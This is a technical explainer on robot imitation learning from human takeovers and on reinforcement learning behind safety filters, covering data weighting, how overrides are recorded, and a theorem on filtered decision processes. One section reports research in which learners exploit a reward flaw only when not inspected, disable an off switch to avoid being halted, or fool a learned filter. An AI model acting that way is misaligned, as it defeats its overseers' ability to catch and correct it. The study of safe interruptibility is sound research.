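But suppose 100 recorded images look practically the same to the network. In 96 of them, the car was driving normally and the label is 0 degrees. In the other four, it was sliding towards the edge, which a single image doesn't show, and the person steered 10 degrees to the left. The squared loss leads the network to output the weighted average of these labels. With equal weights, that is 0.4 degrees. With the weights above, it is

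(4 × 12.5 × 10) / (4 × 12.5 + 96 × 0.52) = 5 degrees.

The car now steers 5 degrees to the left in a situation that is harmless 96% of the time. It may start to weave, which takes it into states that didn't occur in ordinary driving. Giving takeovers more weight makes this worse. Giving the network several consecutive images removes the cause, because it can then estimate the sideways motion.

Engineers give recovery states 50% of the weight because errors there have worse consequences, not because they expect a finished car to spend half its time recovering. Weights that correct covariate shift, by contrast, are meant to match the states the policy will meet in use. No weighting can add states that no run reached.

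### Treating silence as weak approval

A person watching the robot also gives information by not intervening. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) bases a method called Expert Intervention Learning on this idea. If the person leaves the learner alone, its action was probably good enough, though not necessarily what the person would have done. If they take over, the learner's recent driving was probably not good enough, and their actions during the takeover show what to do instead.

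Spencer and colleagues express all this as a constraint on the learner's value function, its estimate of how well a run will go after a given action. One way to turn such a constraint into losses is to let Q(s, a) be the estimated future cost of action a in state s, B the highest acceptable cost, and m a small safety margin:

- where the person let the learner drive: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- just before a takeover: max(0, B + m − Q(s, a))
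- during a takeover, for every action a′ other than the expert's action e: max(0, Q(s, e) + m − Q(s, a′))

Each loss is zero once its condition holds. The policy then chooses the action with the lowest Q.

Suppose the learner drives steadily at 20 centimetres from the lane centre and the expert does not intervene. Cloning would train the next policy to reproduce this driving, including the offset. Here the cost of the learner's steering only has to stay below the limit, so the next policy can drive closer to the centre if it learns to do so from the expert's corrections elsewhere.

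The approval is reliable only while the person is paying attention. At 50 commands a second, someone who looks away for ten seconds approves 500 steps without seeing them. Steps during the person's reaction time also look approved unless the engineers move them to the second group. A cautious person who takes over early marks harmless driving as unacceptable, so the policy learns that person's caution as if the road required it.

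Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated and a real driving task. The method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute, not counting the time the person spent watching, from which it also learned. Mandlekar and colleagues note that the method works only with discrete actions, and the losses above do require a limited set of actions because they compare each one with every other. This is a serious restriction for steering, and even more so for an arm with six or seven joints.

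### A separate weight for each part of the run

Liu and colleagues' system, Sirius, combines the extra weight on takeovers with a judgement about the moments before them. It sorts the steps into four classes: original demonstrations, takeovers, the 15 actions before each takeover, and the rest of the learner's driving. The loss is

The training loss is L = − average over all steps of w(c) log π(a | o), where w(c) is the target share of class c divided by its actual share.

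Takeovers have a target share of one half in training, as in Mandlekar and colleagues' method. The moments before a takeover have a target share of zero, so the policy never imitates them. Demonstrations keep their actual share of the data, and the rest of the time the policy controlled the robot makes up the remainder.

Suppose the 10,000 steps from the earlier example include 2,000 demonstration steps and 300 steps from just before takeovers:

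| Class | Steps | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 400 | 4% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Before takeovers | 300 | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Other learner driving | 7,300 | 73% | 30% | 0.41 |

The effective sample size is about 1,520, nearly the same as before, but demonstrations no longer lose half their weight and the 300 suspect steps no longer serve as examples.

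The published algorithm draws each batch uniformly and then multiplies the losses by the weights. With batches of 16 steps, the size that Liu and colleagues use, and takeovers at 4% of the data, 52% of the batches would contain no takeover steps. The others would contain one or two, each with a weight of 12.5. Drawing the batches in the target proportions instead gives the same average with less variation from batch to batch, which matters when batches are small.

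Liu and colleagues varied the share of takeovers in the training data for two simulated assembly tasks. Success was highest at 50% and fell on either side. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves too little variety in the data. Success also fell when they treated the moments before a takeover as ordinary robot operation, or removed the special treatment of any other class of data.

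They also limited the stored data to 500 runs, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first. In one task this left 15% of the data, yet the policy performed as well as or better than one trained on all of it, and trained about twice as fast. Most of the runs with few takeovers were evidently redundant in that task, but a car that meets a wider range of ordinary situations may depend on them more.

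Liu and colleagues report a 27% gain in success over earlier methods on a physical arm, which inserted gears and packed coffee pods, compared with 8% in simulation. The evidence on the physical arm is thin because they trained only one policy per method and task, tested each policy 32 times, and had one operator per task. A success rate from 32 trials has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The weights could also suit one operator's habits, because reaction time and the decision to step in depend on the person.

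### Corrections as evidence about value

Later methods use takeovers to judge the policy's actions as well as to provide actions for it to copy. Lin and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning method called RLIF, which gives the learner a negative reward when a person takes over. The policy learns to avoid whatever led to the takeover, and the person's actions needn't be close to optimal. HIL-SERL, another reinforcement learning method, stores each correction twice, with the demonstrations and with the learner's recent experience, so that training draws on it more often.

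Lin and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with their own system, in which a program chooses between the learner and two automatic helpers, and a person steps in only for safety. On five tasks with a physical arm, HIL-SERL had an average success rate of 83.7% and a human intervention rate of 54%. Their system had an average success rate of 89.7% and a human intervention rate of 0.8%. The automatic helpers took over much of the person's work, so the comparison doesn't show that the learner needed less help overall.

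Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, also trained its 2025 model π*0.6 on a mixture of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Its method, RECAP, doesn't throw away poor actions. A value function estimates from each observation how the run is likely to end, and an action's advantage is the difference between how things went afterwards and that estimate. Each step then gets a label I, positive if its advantage is high and negative otherwise, and the policy receives the label as an additional input:

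L = − average over all steps of log π(a | o, I).

When the policy is used, the label is always set to positive to prompt the kind of action that went better than expected. The moments before a takeover can therefore stay in the data as examples of what not to do.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* includes a simplified version of RECAP that labels the best 30% of steps positive, along with every step under human control, whatever its estimated advantage. This assumes that people always correct well, so even a hesitant first second at the controls would be labeled positive. The simplified version raised average success over five tasks from 81.0% to about 85.8%. On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success fell from 79.2% to 75.0%, but with 120 trials for each policy, the difference could be chance. The original method trains over several rounds and uses a value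 function learned from many tasks, while the simplified version used one round and a separate value function for each task. These results are therefore weak evidence about RECAP and even weaker evidence about Physical Intelligence's model.

### Takeovers across a fleet of 96 robots

The fleet study uses an older method of learning from takeovers, HG-DAgger. After ordinary behavior cloning, the team used it to train one policy on data from many two-armed robots. This raised average success over the five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%.

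The team's policy predicts 30 actions at a time, which is one second of movement. To exclude actions near the handover, the team uses a step as a training example only if a person supplied all 30 actions that follow from it, or all those left before the run ends. The team also drops a set number of steps at the start of each takeover, because operators often hesitate or move abruptly just after taking control.

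The rule prevents the policy from learning a movement that begins with a correction and ends with the learner's own action, but it also reduces the usable data. If the learner resumes control afterwards, a takeover of 45 steps contains only 16 possible starting points, and one of 29 steps contains none. Training therefore leaves out a quick nudge that solved the problem in half a second. Wang and Kantor likewise discard takeovers shorter than one predicted sequence. The remaining data come from longer takeovers, which tend to stray further from the learner's own states.

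The team also removes the highest-loss examples from each batch, after finding that 5–10% of examples had unusually high losses. Some of these may be operator errors, but the team acknowledges that a high loss doesn't prove the human action wrong. A policy also has a high loss on a good correction in a state it has never handled, so such a filter works against the purpose of weighting, which is to make rare corrections count for more.

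People had control for 58% of the steps in the takeover data for phone packing, and for 40% to 75% in the other tasks. The earlier example with 4% describes a much more competent learner. At 58%, giving takeovers half of each batch would slightly reduce their weight, to 0.86. Training only on the expert's steps also discards less data when the learner controlled less than half of the steps.

As the fleet grew at this stage, with the collection time per robot fixed, success levelled off in two tasks and fell in a third. The team suggests that people couldn't monitor and correct so many robots well enough, though the data also changed in other ways.

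In the next stage, the researchers stopped collecting corrections and let the robots work without takeovers. People only reset the scene, monitored safety and marked each run as a success or failure. The policy trained on actions from successful runs. When a run failed, software took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, searched the successful runs for similar situations, and made those parts more likely to appear in training. With 96 robots, success in phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The average over all five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data.

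This again changes the weights, and the choice of weights mattered a lot. With 16 robots, the search raised the success rate for phone packing from 79.2% to 86.7%, while training on all successful runs equally lowered it to 64.2%. With eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse in two tasks. The study suggests that a small fleet may not produce successes for every kind of failure.

Without takeovers, the runs follow the learner's own state distribution to the end, because no expert steers the robot into states the expert chooses. Training only on successes still removes the states from which the learner never recovered. The method also needs failures that do little harm. A robot can drop a screw or misplace a charging cable many times a day, but a car can't leave the road that often just to identify which situations to train on.

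## Reinforcement learning behind a safety filter

A safety filter can protect a robot while it learns from reward in tasks where unrestricted failures would do too much damage. The learning algorithm uses only the recorded states, actions and rewards, so when the filter changes an action, what the robot learns depends heavily on whether the software records the original action or the replacement.

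*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers on filters that guarantee safety during both training and use. It defines such a filter by a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the software can prove action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The proof has to cover more than the next time step. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and receives ten commands a second. It needs 10 metres to stop, and coasting for one more command uses up 1 metre. The filter permits coasting at 12 metres from the wall, because 11 metres would remain, and blocks it at 10.5 metres. If every permitted action leads only to states that also have a permitted action, a car that starts safe can stay safe for the whole run.

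This guarantee requires a model of the robot with error bounds wide enough to include everything the real robot does, so the filter may block harmless actions. If the bounds allow for wet brakes that slow the car at only 4 m/s², the filter enforces the 12.5-metre distance on a dry road too, and the learner gets no data on how the car behaves closer to the wall at that speed.

### Replacement, projection and masking

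Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by how they handle forbidden actions. Suppose a car can steer from −30 to 30 degrees, but the filter permits only −10 to 10 at its current location, and the learner proposes 15.

- Action replacement discards the proposal and executes another permitted action. It can be a random one or the command of a failsafe controller, perhaps 0 degrees.
- Action projection executes the permitted action closest to the proposal, here 10 degrees.
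- Action masking lets the learner choose only among permitted actions. If the choices are left, right and straight on, the software removes the forbidden ones before the learner picks. For continuous steering, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the whole range into the permitted one, so a proposal of 15 degrees becomes 5, and a proposal of 6 becomes 2.

The three methods leave different actions in the data. If the learner's proposals scatter evenly around a limit of 10 degrees, projection executes exactly 10 degrees on half of the steps. Random replacement swaps blocked proposals for actions from across the whole permitted range, while a failsafe controller replaces them all with its own command. Krasowski and colleagues also found that projection often left a smaller permitted range at the next step, so a few blocked proposals in a row could leave the learner with hardly any choice.

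Masking by squeezing changes permitted proposals as well as forbidden ones. For example, the same network output steers the car 15 degrees on an open road and 5 degrees beside a wall. If engineers later removed the mask, the policy would steer too sharply where space is tight.

### What to store after an override

Suppose a car stands at a junction with two possible commands. "Forward" would cause a crash with a reward of −100. The filter turns it into "brake", which has a reward of −1. The run ends after this one step. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record the override:

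| What the software stores | Record | Estimate for "forward" | Estimate for "brake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | "forward", −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Executed action | "brake", −1 | None from data | −1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty of 0.5 | "forward", −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Both, with the penalty on the proposed action | "forward", −1.5 and "brake", −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

The estimates for "brake" in the first and third rows come from steps on which the learner proposed it.

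Storing the proposed action produces a tie between the two commands, which is correct while the filter is on because either one makes the car brake. Krasowski and colleagues show that under replacement, all blocked actions in a state have the same expected reward and the same probabilities of leading to each next state. A learner therefore can't use this data to distinguish a slightly risky command from a disastrous one. Without the filter, a learner that breaks the tie at random would average −50.5 at this junction.

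Storing the executed action produces a true record, since braking did result in a reward of −1. But the estimate for "forward" is never updated. If the software starts all estimates at 0, "forward" stays at 0, which is above −1, so the learner keeps proposing it at every junction. If the estimates start at −10, the learner brakes. The learner's choice depends on the starting value, no matter how much it drives. A neural network has no separate starting value for each action, so its estimate for "forward" depends on what it learned elsewhere, perhaps on open roads where driving forward is a good idea.

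The penalty makes "brake" the better choice with or without the filter. It doesn't have to be near 100, because in a single decision only the order of the two estimates matters.

Over a longer run, the size of the penalty does matter. Suppose the filter brakes more smoothly than the learner, so that an override lowers the score by only 0.2 before the penalty. "Forward" then scores −0.7 after the 0.5 penalty and "brake" still scores −1, so the learner relies on the filter to brake. If the penalty is too large, the learner may avoid a better route. For example, if a short route earns 3 points more than a detour, but an overcautious filter steps in ten times on the short route, the penalties add up to 5 and the learner takes the detour. With projection, engineers can make the penalty grow with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so that small corrections incur only small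 penalties.

When a mask removes forbidden actions from a discrete set of choices, the learner never proposes one, so the proposed and executed actions are the same. The learner still gets no data on "forward", but this does no harm as long as the mask stays on.

### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated balancing tasks. One used an upside-down pendulum, and the other used a four-rotor drone that could move only in a vertical plane and had to hover at one point despite random disturbances. They trained policies with two versions of the on-policy method PPO, one for continuous actions and one for discrete actions, and with the off-policy methods TD3, SAC and DQN. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone.

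No filtered learner violated the safety limits. Without a filter, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC still had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the drone in the final tests. Replacement gave the highest average reward across the five algorithms. Adding a constant penalty to the proposed action gave the best training curves and the fewest overrides under both replacement and projection.

The final tests on the drone show how much the storage choice depends on the algorithm. The table gives the average reward (closer to zero is better) and, in brackets, the share of steps with an override. Replacement here means a random permitted action.

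| Algorithm and filter | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO continuous, replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO continuous, projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| PPO discrete, replacement | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| PPO discrete, projection | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
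| TD3, replacement | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| SAC, replacement | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |

PPO did worst in every row when it stored the executed action. It kept proposing forbidden actions on 68% to 86% of steps, much like the learner at the junction that never stops proposing "forward". For TD3 and SAC, the choice of which action to store made little difference, and the gaps were about as small as the variation between tests.

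Storing the executed action helped when the filter used projection and hurt when it used replacement, averaged over the training curves of all five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the stored action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The effect is strongest in PPO, which is designed for data from the current policy.

A policy that draws its steering from a normal distribution makes the reason visible. An on-policy update shifts the mean μ in proportion to

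(a − μ)/σ²,

where a is the stored action and σ the standard deviation, multiplied by how much better the step went than expected. Let μ be 12 degrees, σ 2 degrees, and the limit 10 degrees. Projection stores 10, for a factor of −0.5. Random replacement might store −4, for a factor of −4, which is eight times as strong. The policy itself would practically never steer −4 degrees, because that is eight standard deviations from its mean. Errors in what the learner expected cancel out on average over actions drawn from the policy, but they don't cancel over actions drawn by the filter.

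According to this explanation, projection is less harmful than replacement, but that doesn't make storing the executed action a good choice for PPO. The averaged training curves show a benefit under projection, but the final tests of PPO contradict it.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty wherever possible and storing the executed action only with off-policy methods. They found that replacing actions with those of a failsafe controller, combined with the penalty, was simple to build and among the best performers. Masking suits discrete actions. They advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable controller, because tiny numerical errors can leave the software with no permitted solution, and it then needs a fallback. They also warn that the penalty may need tuning in other settings, or may fail if the learner finds a way to exploit the reward.

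Two small balancing tasks are limited evidence for such advice. The filter also stayed on in the final tests of the filtered learners, so the rewards don't show which storage choice yields a policy that works without the filter.

### Which policy the learner converges to

The storage choice also determines which problem the learner solves. Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, using a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of the next state, rewards and a discount factor γ. The modified version adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. This function can describe a filter, a person with a stop button or a damaged motor.

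They compare learning rules that would all find the same policy if nothing changed the actions. Three of them keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after the robot executes a in s. After a step with reward r that ends in state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the highest estimate over all actions a′.
- Virtual Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the learner's policy, whether or not the robot executes it.
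- Empirical Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action that the robot does execute in s′.

Evolution strategies keep no such estimates. They try out whole policies and favour the ones with the highest total reward.

Consider a car that can take a short road or a long one. The long road is worth 5 points. On the short road the car reaches a narrow gap, where "go" is worth 10 points and "stop" is worth 0. A nervous supervisor turns "go" into "stop" 80% of the time. With γ set to 1, the learners value the short road as follows:

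| Method | Value of the short road | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Short |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Short |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Long |
| Evolution strategies | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Long |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa find the policy that would be best without overrides, even though every run they learned from had overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides in later steps but not for the current action, and for some problems its equations have no solution. Evolution strategies account for overrides completely. The short road is the right choice if the supervisor will be gone when the car is in use, and the long road is right if the supervisor stays.

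These results extend Orseau and Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility, the property that a learner behaves as if interruptions didn't exist. According to Langlois and Everitt, Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa ignore interruptions that temporarily replace the policy with a fixed one, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt allow the override to depend on the learner's policy in any way. They also point out that Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides despite being on-policy. This corrects a guess by Leike and colleagues, who saw the contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa in experiments in 2017 and attributed it to Q-learning being off-policy.

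All three rules that use Q update the estimate for the executed action. If the software stores the proposed action instead, Q-learning accounts for the override as part of how the world responds to a command. "Go" is then worth 2 points on average, and the learner takes the long road. This works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, not on what it would do in other states.

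Reinforcement learning optimizes the policy to run without the filter if the stored action is the one the robot executed, and to run with the filter if it is the one the policy proposed.

### When the filter never lets an action through

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning achieves the first of these aims, converging to the policy that would be best without overrides, if the robot executes every action in every state infinitely often. The supervisor at the gap lets "go" through 20% of the time, so the condition can hold there. At the junction, the filter blocks "forward" every time, so the condition fails and the proof does not apply.

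The usual remedy, having the learner propose a random action now and then, doesn't help at the junction because the filter blocks random proposals too. Langlois and Everitt note that this kind of exploration has no guarantee once something can change the actions. The equation for "forward" still contains the reward of −100, but that reward will never appear in the recorded data.

The gap also distorts the estimates for earlier states. Suppose the network generalizes from open roads and wrongly estimates the value of "forward" at the junction as 50. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, so it also assigns 50 to taking the road to the junction, when the true value with the filter on is −1. The robot then heads for junctions. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning for masking that uses the highest estimate among permitted actions only, which gives −1. If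 the robot executes every permitted action often enough, this version solves an ordinary problem with fewer actions and finds the best policy that the filter permits. The robot still needs the mask when it follows that policy, because the estimate for "forward" remains a guess.

Letting a few forbidden actions through would restore the missing data. If the filter passed one proposal in a hundred, the learner would learn about the −100 after a hundred proposals on average, and the robot would crash once. The theorem requires infinitely many crashes. It also assumes a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action, which no robot with a camera can have.

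A permanent filter therefore differs from an occasional interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's result gives some reason to expect that a learner will ignore a person who sometimes presses the stop button, but not that it will learn what happens beyond a limit it can never cross. Krasowski and colleagues concede that unfiltered learners may sometimes be better informed because they explore unsafe actions.

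### Learners that work around an override

A learner that accounts for overrides can also learn to avoid them. Langlois and Everitt built a small test in which the learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other setting 10% of the time. Completing the task as intended earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point in simulation and 3 in reality. When the learner enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run, with a penalty of 3 points.

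In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places. They averaged −2.6 points because the supervisor caught them nearly every time. Empirical Sarsa went to the simulation and exploited the flaw there, averaging 0.6. Evolution strategies found a policy that exploits the flaw in reality but not in simulation. It averages 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 for a policy that never exploits the flaw. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning here despite its poor score, because its attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

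In another test, a supervisor could halt the learner unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. But empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies were safer when the learner could damage itself. In a grid world with a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made later actions partly random, they avoided the whisky, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it.

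Q-learning can teach a robot to avoid faults without giving it an incentive to prevent a supervisor's interruptions. The engineer stores the proposed action when a fault in the robot caused the override, and the executed action when a supervisor did. The software can do this only if the log records the cause of each override.

When the filter is itself a trained network, the learner may also start producing inputs that fool it. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which this happened.

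### Human takeovers on real robots

On physical robot arms, a person often acts as the safety filter. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches the robot learn and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from. The reward is 1 when a trained image classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. For tasks with contact, a lower-level controller also limits how hard the arm can push.

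The two copies of each correction go into separate buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 runs by a person, and the training buffer also holds the learner's own steps. Each batch takes half of its steps from each. Suppose there are 2,000 demonstration steps and 10,000 training steps, 1,000 of them under human control. Corrections make up 8% of all recorded steps. In a batch, their share is

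0.5 × 1,000/10,000 + 0.5 × 1,000/3,000 = 22%,

so each correction counts 2.6 times as much as it would with uniform sampling.

Corrections enter the data as executed actions, which suits the off-policy algorithm, but they also leave a gap in the data like the one at the junction. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, since these inflate value estimates early in training and can make training unstable. This is likely because every state along such a takeover leads to a reward, so the network also predicts success for actions the learner hasn't tested there. In their experience, learning is faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore.

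The HIL-SERL policies succeeded in all 100 trials on every task, including inserting memory cards and using two arms to fit a car dashboard. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt. Policies trained by imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%, with 29% for the memory card and 2% for the belt. For most tasks, these policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. The HIL-SERL policies took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

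Takeovers were essential for some tasks. Without them, reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations reached 48% success on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task, though it mastered flipping an object in a pan. In the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted, takeovers had stopped by the end of training, so the last runs followed the learner's own state distribution, apart from the controller's limits. A permanent filter would not allow the learner to do this.

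Newer work tries to outperform Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes its value estimates around the actions people choose when they correct the robot. It compares its method with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a physical arm. Its ablation tests run the final policies without human help, so corrections can't raise the scores.

UniIntervene++, by Lin and colleagues, keeps HIL-SERL's learning rule, but its interventions come from two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the other plans the task from estimated object positions. Steps by either helper go into both buffers, as human corrections do in HIL-SERL. A scheduler chooses whether the learner or one of the helpers controls the arm. It receives a small penalty for each call to a helper and learns from the results which choice works best.

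People and helpers together still controlled 56% of the training steps, slightly more than the operator did with HIL-SERL, so the protection affected the learner's data about as much as before. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher than with HIL-SERL. The standard error of that gain is nearly 3 points, which accounts only for the number of test runs and not for differences between training runs.

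A scheduler that relies too heavily on the helpers can leave the learner with too little practice to show whether it has improved. The regular stretches without help, or probes, are meant to prevent this. The learner passes a probe if it completes the task, or if it covers enough of the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next probe, and a safety failure shortens it. On a task that involved moving a ring, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%. Choosing among the three at fixed odds gave 75%. Every version with a scheduler included the probes, so their separate effect is unknown.

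## Keeping the safety filter in use or training to do without it

The operators of HIL-SERL intervened less and less as the robot learned, so the finished policy could work without them. A safety filter doesn't tire and can stay on for as long as the robot is in use. Whether it stays on determines how closely the training runs resemble the robot's later work:

| Filter in training | Filter in use | State distributions | What can go wrong |
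|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Match | The robot can't do without the filter |
| On | Off | Differ, because the robot can now pass the filter's limit | The policy has no experience beyond the limit |
| Off | On | Differ, because overrides lead to states that were rare in training | The policy keeps pushing against the limit |
| Off | Off | Match | The robot crashes while it learns |

The matches hold for the finished policy as long as the filter and the surroundings stay the same. Stored runs from earlier versions of the policy still differ from the finished policy's runs in use, as in any reinforcement learning.

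### A decision process that includes the filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy can learn its task just as well with an ideal filter, as long as the filter stays on when the policy is used. Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how well a policy can learn.

Their definitions begin with a set of forbidden states, such as collisions. Some other states make a forbidden state unavoidable, such as those in which a car is too close to a wall to stop in time. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some controller can avoid the forbidden states forever. An action is safe in state s if every state it might lead to lies in Ω.

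Write f(s, a) for the action that the robot executes when the learner proposes a. The filter f is perfect if, in every state in Ω,

- f(s, a) is safe, whatever the learner proposes, and
- f(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

The filtered decision process treats this filter as part of the robot's surroundings. It has the states in Ω and all the original actions, but its transition probabilities and rewards are those of the executed action:

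P_f(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, f(s, a)) and r_f(s, a) = r(s, f(s, a)).

The theorem assumes that every run starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities change over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays the same, along with some technical conditions on the sets involved. Suppose a policy's expected discounted reward in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible. Then the policy and filter together never reach a forbidden state, and their reward is within ε of what the best safe policy could earn. The argument has five steps:

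1. The run starts in Ω, and every executed action keeps it there, so the robot never reaches a forbidden state.
2. In each state, the learner can bring about every safe action by proposing it, and can't bring about any other.
3. The best choice is therefore worth the same in both problems. For any estimate V of the value of later states, the maximum of r(s, f(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] over all proposals equals the maximum of r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] over the safe actions.
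4. With a discount factor γ below 1, repeating this calculation leads to a single set of values from any starting estimate. The best achievable value in each state is thus the same in both problems.
5. The policy earns the same rewards in the filtered process as it does on the robot with the filter on, because the executed actions are the same. A policy within ε of the best in one problem is therefore within ε of the best in the other.

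If a learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes, that guarantee still applies with the safety filter in use, because the filtered process is also an ordinary decision process. The algorithm's other conditions, such as trying every action often enough, must still hold. Large neural networks trained on robots usually have no such guarantee, even without a filter.

### Where the theorem stops

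The theorem applies to the policy and filter together. At the junction in the previous section, a policy that always proposes "forward" earns −1, as much as the best safe policy, because the filter makes the car brake. Without the filter, the car crashes immediately.

An over-cautious filter violates the second condition, so the learner can find only the best policy the filter permits. For example, if the filter keeps a delivery robot out of a doorway it could pass through safely, and the detour adds 40 seconds to each trip, training cannot remove that delay.

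A filter that misses dangers breaks the first condition, and the damage depends on how often the policy relies on the filter. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000, and the robot receives 50 commands a second. If 10% of the policy's proposals are dangerous, one gets through every 33 minutes on average. If 0.1% are dangerous, one gets through every 56 hours. Dangerous proposals carry no penalty behind a perfect filter, so the reward alone doesn't train the policy to make fewer of them. If a dangerous action that the filter misses earns a high reward, the policy will learn to propose it more often.

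Replacing the filter after training can lower the reward even if both filters are perfect. Suppose the new filter responds to "forward" at the junction by pulling over, which is safe but gives a reward of −5. The policy still proposes "forward", even though proposing "brake" would give −1. The choice of perfect filter makes no difference only if the policy never proposes an unsafe action.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot outside Ω. A hard shove can put a walking robot in a state from which it can't avoid every forbidden state, and the definition of a perfect filter doesn't cover what should happen next.

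### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving faster around a circle and keeping closer to the line. It must again stay inside the wall.

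Nobody can compute a perfect filter exactly for a robot with 40 or 72 sensor readings. Oh and colleagues instead trained a fallback controller and a network that estimates whether this controller can still keep the car safe. One of their two filters uses that estimate. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and accepts the action only if the car can come safely to a near standstill.

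They trained five policies per method and task, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The simulating filter allowed no violations. The estimating filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods. One of those methods ended the run at each violation, and the other, Constrained Policy Optimization, kept the expected cost of violations within a set limit. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On Circle, policies trained with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the highest reward, probably because fast driving near the wall would otherwise end many runs early.

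These results agree with the theorem, but they make the filters look better than they are in two ways. The violation counts exclude the 2 million steps used to train the fallback controller, 13 to 20 times as many as each task policy received. One filter can serve many tasks, so this training need not be repeated for each, but it must be done before the first. The simulating filter also predicts the movements of a simulated car, so its predictions are far more accurate than they would be for a real car on a wet road. Oh and colleagues report no tests of the finished policies without a filter.

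### The drone experiments

Before the theorem, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, had examined the practical side with a small four-rotor drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. Their filter plans a short flight at every time step. It looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that still lets the drone reach a region where a simple controller can keep it safe. They combined three changes to ordinary training:

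- The filter corrects the learner's actions during training as well as in use.
- The learner pays a penalty of α times the squared size of each correction.
- Each run starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe flight. The software draws starting states at random and rejects the others.

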